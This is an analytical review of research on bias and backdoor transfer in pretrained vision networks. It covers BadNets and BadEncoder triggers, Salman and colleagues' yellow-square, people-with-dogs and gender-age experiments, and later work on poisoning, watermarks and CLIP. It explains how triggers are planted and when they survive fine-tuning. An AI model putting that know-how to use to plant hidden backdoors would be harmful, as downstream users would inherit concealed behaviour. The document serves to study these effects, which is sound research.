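The closest parallel also uses traffic signs. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) used the *BadNets* method to train a network on 19,829 images of German signs, with a small checkerboard in the corner as the trigger. They then fine-tuned it on 3,158 images of Belgian signs. They chose ten classes that matched across the two countries. The network slowly unlearned the trigger during fine-tuning, so its accuracy on triggered signs rose again.

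They describe the user fine-tuning the network's weights and don't mention freezing any layers. If all the layers were trained, that may explain why the trigger faded. The experiment can't confirm this, because its network, trigger and data all differ from those in the Swedish experiment. The evidence for the gradual decline is also limited. The published version, *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2023), shows the curve for a single example over 20 passes through the data and gives no exact values.

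Sha, He and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*, found a similar decline on other images. They planted a *BadNets* trigger in a network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and fine-tuned all its layers on CIFAR-10, which has ten. Success here means that the trigger sends images to one particular class, whichever that turns out to be. The success rate was 37.8% after one pass through the data, about 20% after 20 passes and 22.1% after 100. Part of this remainder may not come from the trigger, because each class makes up a tenth of the CIFAR-10 test images and even an unaffected network would assign about 10% of them to any given class.

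Sha and colleagues also compared frozen and trainable layers using a different backdoor attack, BadEncoder. The attacker optimizes the network so that any image with the trigger produces nearly the same features as a chosen target image. They pretrained a network on CIFAR-10 and adapted it to STL10, another set of photographs in ten classes. With the pretrained layers frozen, the trigger worked 99.8% of the time. When they trained every layer, the rate fell to 12.7% within one pass. But when they pretrained a network on STL10 and adapted it to CIFAR-10, the rate fell to 0.2% even though they trained only the new classifier.

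## A yellow square on ImageNet dogs

Five years after Gu and colleagues' traffic-sign experiment, Salman and colleagues used a similar trigger to test what determines whether it survives transfer. They added a yellow square to some of ImageNet's dog photographs, trained networks on the modified dataset, and transferred the networks to other image datasets whose training images had no squares. They then varied the number of squares, the trainable layers, the target data and the architecture.

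ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and 118 of them are dogs, mostly single breeds. If the classes are about equal in size, dogs make up 11.8% of the dataset, or roughly 150,000 images. Adding the square to 10% of the dog images therefore changes about 15,000 images, or 1.2% of the dataset.

### Why the labels stayed correct

A standard backdoor attack would add the square to images of teapots, trucks and mushrooms and label them "dog". This links the square to dogs, but the wrong labels may also change what the network learns about all of these objects. Salman and colleagues avoided this by adding squares only to images of dogs and keeping every label.

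Correct labels also make the planted bias more like one that could arise by accident. A dataset could acquire a similar bias without any mislabelled images if many of its dog pictures came from one website that prints a yellow logo in the corner.

The drawback of correct labels is that they train the network less strongly to use the square, because the gradient, and therefore each training step, is proportional to the model's error. If the network already gives a photograph of a dog with a square a 95% probability of being a dog, the error is 0.05. If it gives a teapot relabelled as a dog a 1% probability, the error is 0.99, about 20 times as large, and only the square can reliably reduce it. In a photograph of a real dog, fur, ears and a muzzle can also reduce the error. The square probably had an effect anyway because a bright patch of fixed colour and shape is very easy to learn, and the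 network could learn it before it had learned to recognize dogs.

The square also carries no information about breed. It narrows the choice from 1,000 classes to 118, but the network still has to learn real features of dogs to tell the breeds apart. Some units therefore probably respond to both squares and dog features, and a bias passes most easily through a new last layer when units are shared in this way.

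### Frozen layers and trainable layers

Salman and colleagues began with fixed-feature transfer, which retrains only the last layer. They present this as the method of Gu's group, though that group had retrained three layers. Across the target datasets, adding the square to test pictures caused more mistakes in networks pretrained on data with squares than in the control networks. The paper's text gives the direction of this difference without percentages, and its charts show the spread over five trials.

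Most of the target datasets cover subjects other than dogs, such as flowers, food or aircraft, so "dog" was often no longer a possible label. The square still changed the predictions, which means that it changed the output of the frozen layers and that the new last layer relied partly on what had changed.

Batch normalization may have made the reaction to the square stronger. The ResNet-18 that Salman and colleagues used has batch normalization layers, which rescale each unit's output by its average and spread over recent data. They froze the weights but let these averages and spreads adjust to the target data. A unit that responds mainly to squares varies on ImageNet, where some pictures have squares, but hardly at all on target pictures without them. If its spread fell from 0.5 to 0.1, the same square would produce a rescaled response five times as large, even with the same weights. Gu's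 group deliberately produced a similar effect by multiplying the input weights of the trigger units. This explanation is only an inference from how batch normalization works, and the effect would be small for units that also respond to many other things. Repeating the transfer with the averages and spreads frozen would test it.

For full fine-tuning, Salman and colleagues kept the same training settings and let every weight change. The square still caused more mistakes in the planted networks than in the controls, but the difference was smaller. This decrease fits the linear argument, in which training the earlier layers on data without the trigger weakens the effect of a shared unit without correcting it. It also means that which layers are trained matters even when nothing in the target data penalizes using the square.

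### How often the square appeared

Salman and colleagues varied the share of pretraining pictures with a square to test whether a more common planted feature transfers more strongly. In the source networks, the attack success rate (ASR) rose with the share of pictures containing the square. After transfer, the ASR showed no clear trend with that share, but the square still caused extra mistakes even when only a small percentage of the source data had contained it.

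Even 1% of ImageNet's dog pictures is about 1,500 images, so the result does not show that a handful would be enough to transfer the bias. The paper's introduction nevertheless describes it as bias transfer from "just a few images".

A possible explanation is that a small number of squares in pretraining is enough for the earlier layers to learn to detect the square, and additional ones mostly increase the weight the last layer gives to their response. Transfer discards the last layer, so this increase would be lost. Suppose a unit outputs 1 for a square whether squares were rare or common in pretraining, but the last layer's weight from this unit to the dog classes is 0.5 if they were rare and 3 if they were common. The source network trained with common squares would be six times as sensitive to the square, but after transfer both networks would pass on the same output of 1.

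Salman and colleagues conclude more broadly that the strength of the correlation between the trigger and the label does not affect the final network's sensitivity. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, because it varied only how often the square appeared, not how well it predicted "dog". Varying that would have required putting squares on some cats and teapots as well. They also show the downstream result for only one target dataset, CIFAR-10. With five trials at each frequency, they could have missed a modest trend.

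Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) later found, in *Invisible Shortcuts*, that the strength of the correlation does matter for a fainter feature: the traces left by JPEG compression, which discards fine detail to make image files smaller. They defined 22 compression settings and assigned one at random to each ImageNet class. They recompressed every training picture with either its class's setting or a random one, and varied the proportion that got the class setting from none to all. Like the square, each setting narrowed down the possible classes without identifying a single one, because about 45 classes shared it on average.

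Stojnić and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks, a larger relative of the ResNet-18, on these versions and froze them. The stronger the correlation, the more accurately a simple linear classifier could read the compression setting from the frozen features. With no correlation, its accuracy was close to chance. A stronger correlation also made the setting interfere more with recognition. To test this, they labelled each test picture by finding the training pictures with the most similar features. They measured accuracy both when pictures of the correct class shared the test picture's compression setting and when pictures of the wrong classes did. The gap between the two widened as the correlation increased.

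These results need not contradict the yellow-square experiment. Salman's group varied how often the square appeared, whereas Stojnić and colleagues varied how well each compression setting predicted the class and kept the settings about equally common. Stojnić's group measured the effect on ImageNet itself, without transfer to a new task. A yellow square is also easier to detect than a faint compression trace, so a network may learn to detect the square from relatively few examples but learn the trace only when it predicts the class well. If so, the frequency result may hold for obvious triggers but not for the subtle biases in real datasets.

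### Squares on every target class

Salman and colleagues also tried balanced target data, with squares spread at random across all the target classes. This corrected the bias under full fine-tuning but did not fully remove it under fixed-feature transfer.

Frozen layers make the difference because they limit what the new last layer has to work with. Consider again a unit that computes the true feature, 1 for a dog and −1 for a cat, plus 0.8 times the strength of the trigger. If a square has a strength of 3, the unit gives these outputs:

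| Picture | Output of the frozen unit |
|---|---|
| Cat | −1 |
| Dog | 1 |
| Cat with square | −1 + 0.8 × 3 = 1.4 |
| Dog with square | 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.4 |

The cat with a square gets a higher output than the ordinary dog, so a last layer that receives only this output can't classify all four pictures correctly, no matter how many balanced examples the researcher provides.

If a second frozen unit responded only to squares, the last layer could give it a weight of −0.8 and cancel the square's contribution. The last layer of a ResNet-18 receives 512 features, so it can probably cancel some but not all of the reaction to a square, which would explain the incomplete correction. When every layer can change, the network doesn't need a second unit, because mistakes on pictures with squares also produce gradients in the earlier layers, and these can reduce the 0.8 itself.

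How much a layer on top of frozen features can cancel also depends on its training objective. Stojnić and colleagues recompressed ImageNet pictures with different settings and trained a linear layer on top of several frozen networks to hide the compression setting while changing the features as little as possible. The layer consistently reduced the interference from compression, and recognition stayed as accurate as before or improved slightly. It also reduced sensitivity to other traces, such as those left by resizing. An ordinary last layer is trained only to predict the target labels, so it learns to ignore a square only as far as this helps it get those labels right.

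Both remedies require the researcher to know about the feature. Somebody who knows that a downloaded network reacts to yellow squares can easily stamp squares on the target pictures, but most users of a pretrained network do not know about such features and so have no reason to do this.

### Other architectures

In an appendix, Salman and colleagues repeated the basic experiment with several other standard architectures. They trained each one on ImageNet with and without the squares, then transferred it to CIFAR-10 without squares. To fit the larger networks into memory, they cut the batch size (the number of pictures used in each training step) from 1,024 to 512.

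With frozen features, the bias transferred in every architecture tested. With full fine-tuning, the other architectures all seemed more robust to the trigger than ResNet-18. All experiments in the main part of the paper used ResNet-18, so the finding that the bias from squares survives full fine-tuning across many datasets comes from the architecture in which that bias was most persistent.

This considerably narrows the paper's general conclusion that biases in pretrained models tend to remain after fine-tuning. For the yellow square, the evidence is strong when the earlier layers are frozen, since the effect appeared across target datasets and architectures, but weaker when all layers are trained on data without squares. The effect disappears when all layers are trained on balanced data, at least in a ResNet-18. According to the abstract, bias can transfer even when the target data have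 been explicitly de-biased. For squares, this is true only with frozen features, though in the same paper a correlation between gender and age did survive full fine-tuning on balanced faces.

The appendix's comparison of architectures is limited by its target dataset and training settings. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training pictures per class, far more than any other target dataset in the paper, and a larger dataset gives a network more opportunity to move away from its pretrained weights. The other architectures might have kept more of the bias on a small dataset of flowers or pets. They also used training settings chosen for the main experiments, so a difference between architectures could partly reflect how well those settings suited each one.

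### Size and content vary together

Salman and colleagues list eleven target datasets. The last column, calculated from the other figures, gives the average number of training pictures per class.

| Target dataset | Subject | Training pictures | Classes | Pictures per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Flowers | Flowers | 2,040 | 102 | 20 |
| Caltech-101 | Mixed objects | 3,030 | 101 | 30 |
| Oxford Pets | Cats and dogs | 3,680 | 37 | 99 |
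| FGVC Aircraft | Aircraft | 6,667 | 100 | 67 |
| Stanford Cars | Cars | 8,144 | 196 | 42 |
| Caltech-256 | Mixed objects | 15,420 | 257 | 60 |
| SUN397 | Scenes | 19,850 | 397 | 50 |
| Birdsnap | Birds | 32,677 | 500 | 65 |
| CIFAR-10 | Mixed objects | 50,000 | 10 | 5,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | Mixed objects | 50,000 | 100 | 500 |
| Food-101 | Dishes | 75,750 | 101 | 750 |

Comparing these datasets can't show a researcher with few labelled pictures whether a small target set leaves more of the bias in place. Oxford Flowers and CIFAR-10 differ in size, but also in subject, number of classes and image quality. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the most similar pair, have the same total number of pictures but differ in the number of classes and pictures per class.

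Dataset size also affects the amount of training. At 1,024 pictures per step, one pass through Oxford Flowers takes two steps, and one pass through CIFAR-10 takes 49. With the same number of passes, a network fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 gets about 25 times as many updates. A difference in bias between the two could come from the extra pictures or from the extra updates.

Another reason the ASR is hard to compare across datasets is that a square changes an answer only if its effect is larger than the winning class's lead over the runner-up. A square that shifts the scores by 0.3 can flip an answer with a lead of 0.2 but not one with a lead of 0.5. Leads are probably smaller among 500 bird species than among the ten classes of CIFAR-10, which include trucks and frogs. Two networks could therefore react equally to the square internally and still have very different ASRs. Subtracting the control's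 ASR removes the mistakes caused by covering part of the picture, but it does not put the two tasks on the same scale.

The targets may also differ in how much they rely on what the network learned from dogs. A square planted on dogs might matter more for Oxford Pets, which needs dog features, than for aircraft. *A Data-Based Perspective on Transfer Learning* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2023) later developed a framework for tracing how the composition of the source data affects performance on a target task, prompted in part by evidence that removing some source data can improve it. Isolating the effect of the target dataset's size would require fine-tuning on subsets of a single dataset, as Wang and Russakovsky later did with faces.

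### Vision transformers, CLIP and self-supervised networks

Since 2022, many people have moved from networks like ResNet-18 to vision transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of patches, and to networks pretrained on captioned or unlabeled pictures. No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to repeat the yellow-square experiment on these newer networks by planting the square in a source model's training data, training a control model without it, and transferring both to new tasks.

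Some recent studies have done parts of this experiment. *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers* (2025) planted artificial shortcuts in the training data of vision transformers and convolutional networks, but tested the models on the same datasets, without a transfer step. *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers* (2025) included transfer, but studied a natural bias, reliance on where things appear in a picture. This bias was slightly smaller in fine-tuned transformers than in those trained from scratch on the target data. Ramos and colleagues also studied natural biases, in 29 versions of CLIP.

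The closest experiment on caption-trained networks is again by Stojnić and colleagues. From LAION, a large collection of captioned web images, they drew three sets of 6.4 million pictures, chosen to differ in how strongly the caption's subject was associated with camera settings such as aperture and exposure. The associations were 0.396, 0.255 and 0.166 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then trained networks on each set using CLIP's method. Camera traces interfered most with recognition in the networks trained on the strongest association, and the interference tended to be lowest with the weakest. A correlation in the pretraining data can therefore shape the features of a CLIP-style network too. But they did not fine-tune these networks on a new task, and they leave open how much the sensitivity affects downstream tasks.

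The original design does not apply directly to self-supervised networks, which learn without labels, because there is no "dog" label for the square to predict. The DINO family of networks learns by matching different views of the same picture. Stojnić and colleagues found these networks less sensitive to compression and camera traces, but not immune, since such traces can help match two views. A yellow square might help in the same way if it appeared in both.

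There is more evidence on whether deliberately planted triggers survive in modern networks. In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) report that earlier attacks designed to take effect after fine-tuning often succeeded only 1–3% of the time when the victim trained the whole network. Their models included CLIP and DINOv2. Some companies and researchers also plant triggers as watermarks to prove later that a network or dataset is theirs. *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks* (2025) tested five such schemes and found that fine-tuning can erode the watermarks in both convolutional networks and vision transformers.

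Other watermarks last longer. *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking* (2026) pretrained self-supervised networks on watermarked CIFAR-10 pictures and fine-tuned them on two other datasets without watermarks. Whether the watermark survived depended on the method used to plant it. In *ArmSSL* (2026), the watermark remained verifiable after 30 to 100 passes of full fine-tuning. So training every layer on data without the trigger does not always erase it. But ArmSSL's watermark was designed to persist, unlike an accidental correlation or a square on some photographs of dogs.

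## People beside dogs, and gender with age

A yellow square looks the same in every picture, and few other things in a photograph resemble it. Natural cues vary more. A person may appear as a face, a pair of legs or a hand holding a lead, and a network has to learn what these have in common before it can use "person" as a clue. Experiments with the square may therefore exaggerate bias transfer, because the square is so easy to learn. They may also understate it, because a network can represent the square with separate units, while the units that respond to people or gender probably overlap with those the task needs.

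Salman and colleagues tested natural features by selecting photographs instead of editing them. If a collection has labels for both animals and people, a researcher can build a biased set without changing any picture or label, by keeping the photographs of dogs with people and discarding those of dogs without people.

Selecting photographs gives the researcher less control than adding a square to them. Photographs of people often also show sofas, kitchens or picnic tables, so the researcher plants those features too. Similarly, Ramos and colleagues cite an earlier finding that gender in image datasets correlates with the picture's average colour and the subject's pose. The researcher also cannot test the same photograph with and without the person, as is possible with a square, and has to compare different photographs instead.

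### People who appear only with dogs

Salman and colleagues took pictures of cats and dogs from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with labels for the objects in them. Such collections often contain objects that usually appear together. Skis and skateboards, for example, nearly always come with a person, and networks can struggle to recognize them alone. In the main text, the researchers describe a biased source set in which dogs always appeared with people and cats never did. The control's source set had no people at all. The appendix lists these numbers:

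| Source set | Cats with people | Cats without people | Dogs with people | Dogs without people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | 1,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Control | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 100 |

The table's biased row lists 1,000 cats with people and 1,000 dogs without, which contradicts the main text. The same four numbers appear in the same order in the table for the face experiment, so this is probably a copying error. If the main text is right, all the pictures with people showed a dog, whereas if the table is right, 80% did.

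The control row is more worrying. As printed, the control network's source set had ten cats for every dog and was about a ninth the size of the biased network's. With 25 passes and 256 pictures per step, the control network would have had a little over 100 training steps, against nearly 1,000 for the biased network. Unless the "100" in that row is a misprint for "1,000", the two networks differed in much more than their exposure to people.

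To measure the bias, the researchers compared performance on pictures with and without people. A network that treats a person as evidence of a dog should do better on dogs with people than on dogs alone, and worse on cats with people than on cats alone. Before fine-tuning, the biased network leaned towards "dog" more than the control did when people were present. The control also reacted slightly to people, although it had never been trained on pictures of them. Salman and colleagues suspect that other objects in the photographs caused this. If dogs are outdoors more often than cats, for instance, a network could learn to associate parks with dogs, and then respond to the parks in pictures of people.

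They then fine-tuned on 485 cat images and 485 dog images, none of which included people. The biased network remained highly sensitive to people, whether fine-tuning changed only the last layer or every layer. The paper shows the size of the effect only in charts, so its text doesn't show how much of the original bias fine-tuning removed.

The linear argument predicts this for target data without the feature, but the design also made it easy for the bias to survive. The task was to tell dogs from cats both before and after the transfer, so the model could still directly use a link between people and "dog". With the yellow square, by contrast, most of the target tasks had no "dog" label. Fine-tuning also lasted only about 100 steps.

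The control network had seen no people, so some of the difference between the networks may come from the biased one having learned features for people at all, rather than from its linking people with dogs. A control that had seen people equally often with cats and dogs would have learned those features without treating people as a sign of either animal.

### Old men and young women

The face experiment avoids most of these problems. The task was to classify faces in CelebA as young or old. CelebA already contains too many older men and younger women, and Salman and colleagues selected photographs that increased this imbalance.

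| Set | Young men | Young women | Old men | Old women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed source | 1,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Control source | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Target, only women | 0 | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Target, 80% women | 1,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Target, half women | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |

Each set has 10,000 photographs, half of them of old faces, and the source and target sets share no images. Both source sets contain 5,000 men and 5,000 women, so the two networks had equal opportunity to learn what men and women look like. The source sets differ only in how gender is paired with age. Guessing age from gender alone would be right 80% of the time on the skewed source set and 50% on the control set and every target set.

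The skewed source network tended to classify men as old and women as young. It still did so after fine-tuning on women only, both with frozen layers and with full fine-tuning.

In the set of only women, gender is constant, like a flame mixed equally into every picture. An invented linear model shows what this means for the classification of men. Let the score be

score = a × age + b × gender + c

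where age is 1 for old and −1 for young, gender is 1 for a man and −1 for a woman, and a positive score means "old". Suppose skewed pretraining leaves a = 1, b = 1.2 and c = 0. A young man then scores −1 + 1.2 = 0.2, and the model calls him old. An old woman scores 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, and the model calls her young.

Suppose we now fine-tune with squared loss on equal numbers of young and old women. Their scores all start 1.2 too low. Gradient descent corrects half of this error by raising c to 0.6 and the other half by lowering b to 0.6. Old women now score 1 and young women −1, which is correct. But men's scores don't change, because the rise in c cancels the fall in b. A young man still scores −1 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 0.2.

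Adding men to the target data, so that men and women are equal in number and balanced by age, pushes b to zero in the linear model. But Salman and colleagues report in their appendix that the real network pretrained on the skewed source remained more sensitive to gender than the control on all three target sets, under both kinds of transfer. The direction of the sensitivity depended on the proportion of men and women, so the accuracy gap between them did not always favour the same group. Salman and colleagues again don't state the size of these effects in the paper's text.

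The main text and the caption describe the mixed set in the main figure as having equal numbers of men and women, but one sentence in the appendix gives the mix as 80% women and 20% men. The main text is more likely to be correct, because the caption repeats its description twice. The conclusion is the same either way, since the appendix reports a remaining bias for both mixes, and gender carries no information about age in either.

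This result differs from the one for the yellow square, where full fine-tuning on balanced data removed the bias. The difference may be because age and gender share many visual cues, such as hair, skin texture and jaw shape, so a network can't turn off its response to gender without losing some of its ability to judge age. The skewed network may also have learned age less well for the underrepresented groups, since its training data included only 1,000 young men and 1,000 old women. Salman and colleagues note that it had difficulty with these faces. And if fine-tuning used the settings in the appendix, it lasted only about 200 steps, so longer training might have removed more of the bias.

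In *Continual Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Lee, Jung and Moon (2024) studied the same link between gender and age in networks that learn one task after another. They split CelebA into two age-classification tasks, varied the gender bias in the first, and left the second unbiased. Methods designed to stop a network from forgetting earlier tasks carried more bias into the second task than plain fine-tuning did. The transfer mostly grew as these methods put more weight on preserving earlier learning.

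Plain fine-tuning left very little bias in another experiment by Lee and colleagues, which used an artificial feature. They converted most pictures of some CIFAR-100 classes to greyscale and kept most pictures of other classes in colour, with a skew of up to 99%. They then fine-tuned on new classes in which colour and greyscale were equally common. To measure the bias, they switched test images between colour and greyscale and counted how many correct answers became wrong. The rate was 11.53% when the first task had been heavily biased and 10.72% when it had been unbiased. They take this as evidence of bias transfer, but a difference of 0.8 points is small for such a strong correlation in the first task. It is closer to the result for the yellow square on balanced data than to the one for faces.

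### Chain-link fences, tennis balls and hats

People and gender are natural features, but Salman and colleagues had strengthened their correlations by selecting the data. They also looked for biases that ImageNet already contains. They chose features that were each associated with one ImageNet class and easy to overlay on a picture: a chain-like mesh for "chain-link fence", a yellow circle for "tennis ball" and a hat for "cowboy hat". Overlaying each feature on ImageNet pictures shifted the ImageNet-trained source network's predictions towards the matching class.

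They then fine-tuned ImageNet networks on CIFAR-10, which has no classes for fences, tennis balls or hats, and overlaid the same features on its test images. The mesh and the yellow circle each skewed the networks' predictions heavily towards one of the ten classes, whether the earlier layers were frozen or trainable. Networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 still spread their predictions almost evenly. Pretrained networks were also affected by the hat on CIFAR-10, by the mesh on datasets of birds, flowers, food and scenes, and by the yellow circle on CIFAR-100 and datasets of aircraft, birds and scenes.

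The labels changed in these tests, a case the experiments on pets and faces did not cover. The network could no longer predict "chain-link fence", but the mesh still made it more likely to predict some other label.

Comparing a pretrained network with one trained from scratch provides weaker evidence about the cause, because the two differ in everything a network can learn from more than a million ImageNet photographs. The pretrained network may react to the mesh because mesh appears with fences in ImageNet, or because learning 1,000 classes made it more sensitive to fine textures. Planting a correlation can separate these explanations, since the control is also pretrained on ImageNet and lacks only the planted correlation. The nearest equivalent for the fence would be to remove the fence pictures, pretrain again, and compare the two pretrained networks after fine-tuning.

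Whether the mesh is a spurious feature is also debatable. Flowers are irrelevant to whether an insect is a butterfly, but a chain-link fence is defined by its mesh, so a network that ignored the mesh would do worse on the source task. The mesh becomes irrelevant only on CIFAR-10. The experiment therefore shows that sensitivity to a useful upstream feature can cause mistakes downstream, which matters to users but is not quite the same as inheriting a false association.

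Counting the answers in each class can also miss mistakes. If a mesh made a network call every cat a dog and every dog a cat, the totals would not change. The even spread of answers from networks trained from scratch rules out a strong bias towards one class, but it does not show that the mesh did not reduce their accuracy.

### Where pretraining slightly reduced a bias

A natural bias can also be weaker after pretraining than without it, as with the slightly smaller position bias that *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers* found in fine-tuned transformers. These networks add a position embedding to each patch of the picture, a list of numbers that encodes where the patch was. The paper measures how much the classification depends on these embeddings:

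position bias = P / (P + I)

where P is the contribution of the position embeddings to the output and I is the contribution of the image content. A value of 0.2 means that position accounts for a fifth of the total.

A small transformer pretrained on ImageNet scored about 0.2. The researchers fine-tuned it on several datasets and compared the results with transformers trained from scratch on the same data. They speculate that the bias was smaller after fine-tuning because a network that already has one pattern of position bias does not easily adjust to another, and so uses position less.

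The difference may be due to chance. Repeated measurements of a single network varied little, with a standard deviation of 0.0039, but the researchers trained each network in the transfer comparison only once. Less position bias is also not always an improvement. One of the datasets consists of photographs of house numbers, and the task is to read the middle digit, which requires knowing where the digits are. Position is of no use in another dataset, which consists of satellite images.

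Even so, the comparison shows why pretraining need not always add bias. A mesh does not help predict any class in CIFAR-10, so a network trained from scratch has almost no mesh bias, and pretraining can only increase it. Position is useful in most photographs, because people tend to put their subject in the centre. A network trained from scratch therefore learns some position bias from the target data, and a pretrained network may end up with more or less than that.

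The target data matter in the same way in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026), a study of chest X-rays. In a transformer pretrained on ImageNet, one attention head, a component that weights some image patches more heavily than others, focused on the written annotations in the corners of 61.5% of the X-rays. After the researchers fine-tuned all 12 layers, it did so in 62.5%, including 121 of the original 123. But the fine-tuning X-rays still had annotations, in a consistent format that could help the network predict the label, so the bias may have persisted because fine-tuning rewarded it. Wang and Russakovsky, who also worked with CelebA and COCO, varied the fine-tuning data directly to measure such effects.

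## A gender-trained network and the size of the fine-tuning set

In Salman and colleagues' face experiment, a link between gender and age survived fine-tuning on balanced data. A year later, Wang and Russakovsky used the same collection of faces and reached a more hopeful conclusion. They found that networks can inherit gender bias from pretraining, but that this bias fades with enough fine-tuning images, and that modest changes to the mix of images can make a fine-tuned network much less biased.

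### Gender as the upstream task

The gender-trained network and its three controls, for hats, bangs and chubby faces, were ResNet-50s. Wang and Russakovsky fine-tuned every layer of each network to recognize, one at a time, 11 other CelebA attributes, such as earrings and eye bags. They chose the learning rate and weight decay from 20 combinations and did each training run five times.

This differs from planting a correlation. Salman and colleagues' skewed source network had learned to use gender as evidence of age, while the gender-trained network learned to recognize gender itself, from labels that did not link men with eye bags. It may still have learned some links between gender and other attributes, because earrings help to identify women and could have become part of its gender features. But mostly it began fine-tuning with good gender features and a new last layer that did not yet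 use them.

Gender features were often useful for predicting the labels in the fine-tuning data. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) note in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* that 24% of the women in CelebA are blond but only 2% of the men. With equal numbers of women and men, the correlation level would be 92%.

In *BiasFlow*, Deng, Lin and Yang (2026) trained a network to recognize blond hair, using a method that concentrates on whichever combination of gender and hair colour has the highest loss. Accuracy on the worst-performing group was 86.3%. They then froze the network's features and trained a new last layer on ordinary CelebA data, in which gender and hair colour are correlated. Accuracy on the worst group fell to 40.7%, about the same as for a network that never had the special training (40.0%). A separate classifier could still predict gender from the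 frozen features with 92.5% accuracy. Gender features may therefore do little harm until correlated data teach a new last layer to rely on them.

### Four of 11 attributes

Wang and Russakovsky measured bias as the false positive rate for women minus the rate for men. If a network wrongly detects eye bags on 10% of the women without them and 30% of the men without them, the difference is −0.20. They set the threshold for a positive answer so that each network predicted an attribute as often as the attribute occurred. Otherwise a network could have few false positives just by rarely giving a positive answer.

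With 1,024 fine-tuning images, the gender-trained network was more biased than all three controls on four attributes: earrings, brown hair, blond hair and eye bags. On the other seven, at least one control was just as biased.

The count alone is weak evidence, because even if pretraining on gender made no difference, the gender-trained network would be the most biased of the four on about a quarter of the 11 attributes, or nearly three. Which attributes were affected matters more, and Wang and Russakovsky used a regression to test two possible explanations.

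The two factors were the correlation level in the fine-tuning data and salience, meaning how much easier gender is to learn than the attribute. To measure salience, the researchers trained a network on faces where gender and the attribute always went together, for example women with glasses and men without. The network could get every answer right by using either cue, so they then tested it on equal numbers of all four combinations to find out which one it had learned.

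They measured this with the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a network scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. If the network's scores separated women from men with an AUC of 0.9 but glasses from no glasses with only 0.6, it had mostly learned gender, and the difference of 0.3 would count towards a positive salience score. They repeated the test with the pairing reversed. In practice, glasses are easier to learn than gender, and a slightly open mouth is harder.

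The regression used each attribute twice, once at its natural correlation level and once with images selected to bring that level to 80%. This gave 22 observations.

| Factor | Estimated effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning correlation level | 2.19 | 0.53 to 3.85 |
| Salience of gender relative to the attribute | 1.30 | 0.27 to 2.34 |

Pretraining on gender added more bias when gender predicted the attribute better, and also when the attribute was harder to learn than gender.

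The effect sizes are very uncertain. The upper end of the interval is about seven times the lower end for correlation level and nearly nine times for salience. The 22 observations also come from only 11 attributes, each used twice with the same salience. Wang and Russakovsky could change the correlation level by selecting images, but they could only observe salience. Attributes that are hard to learn may differ from the rest in other ways, such as their size in the picture.

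### From 16 images to 130,000

To test the effect of data size, Wang and Russakovsky fine-tuned on sets that doubled in size from 16 to 8,192 images, and then on the full set of about 130,000. They compared the gender-trained network with the control with the highest AUC at 1,024 images, and with a network that started from random weights.

On small fine-tuning sets, the gender-trained network usually had a larger difference in false positives than the control. The two networks converged at about 512 images for earrings and about 4,096 for eye bags. This order matches the regression, since earrings are easier to learn relative to gender and less strongly correlated with it.

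The figure for earrings puts convergence at 512 images, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier count, where earrings were one of the four attributes still affected at 1,024. The extra bias at 1,024 was probably small, since earrings showed the least of the four, and the convergence points are approximate readings from noisy curves.

The networks can converge and still be biased, because a network can learn to use gender from the fine-tuning data alone if gender predicts eye bags there. With more images, the gender-trained network and the control both approach the bias in the target data, and the choice between them no longer makes a difference. The network that started from random weights was less biased on small sets but also much less accurate. On the full set, all three had similar accuracy and bias.

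Cohen-Wang and colleagues prove a version of this for a linear model with logistic loss. If the loss has a minimum and gradient descent runs until it converges, the final weights are

final weights = w* + w⊥

where w* depends only on the fine-tuning data, and w⊥ is the part of the starting weights at right angles to every fine-tuning input. Gender varies among the faces, so with enough data its weight depends on those faces and not on pretraining. The yellow square, by contrast, belongs to the second term. With only 16 faces, much of what distinguishes men from women may also lie outside the span of the data, which would explain why pretraining matters most on small sets.

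The theorem does not give the number of images a deep network needs. The experiment also does not isolate the effect of the number of images. A larger set usually means more training steps, so some of the convergence may come from longer training.

### No universal threshold

A researcher can't assume 4,096 images is a safe number. Earrings and eye bags differ by a factor of eight, even though both are attributes of similar, front-facing portraits. Wang and Russakovsky also describe a case in their paper's supplement where more data widened the gap.

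For that test they pretrained one network to classify gender and a control to recognize outdoor parks, then fine-tuned both on everyday photographs from COCO. Before fine-tuning, they trained a simple model to guess a person's gender from the objects in the picture. They split the photographs into the half where it guessed best, in which objects and gender were strongly correlated, and the half where it guessed worst, in which the correlation was weaker. They measured how much each network's predictions exaggerated the associations in the data.

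On the strongly correlated half, the gender-trained network differed from the control, and the difference grew as the fine-tuning set increased from 1,000 to 10,000 images. The researchers suggest that the correlation was so useful that the network kept benefiting from it. On the less correlated half, the choice of source network made no difference. When they blurred the objects, which made gender relatively easier to learn, the gap shrank with more data, as it had for faces.

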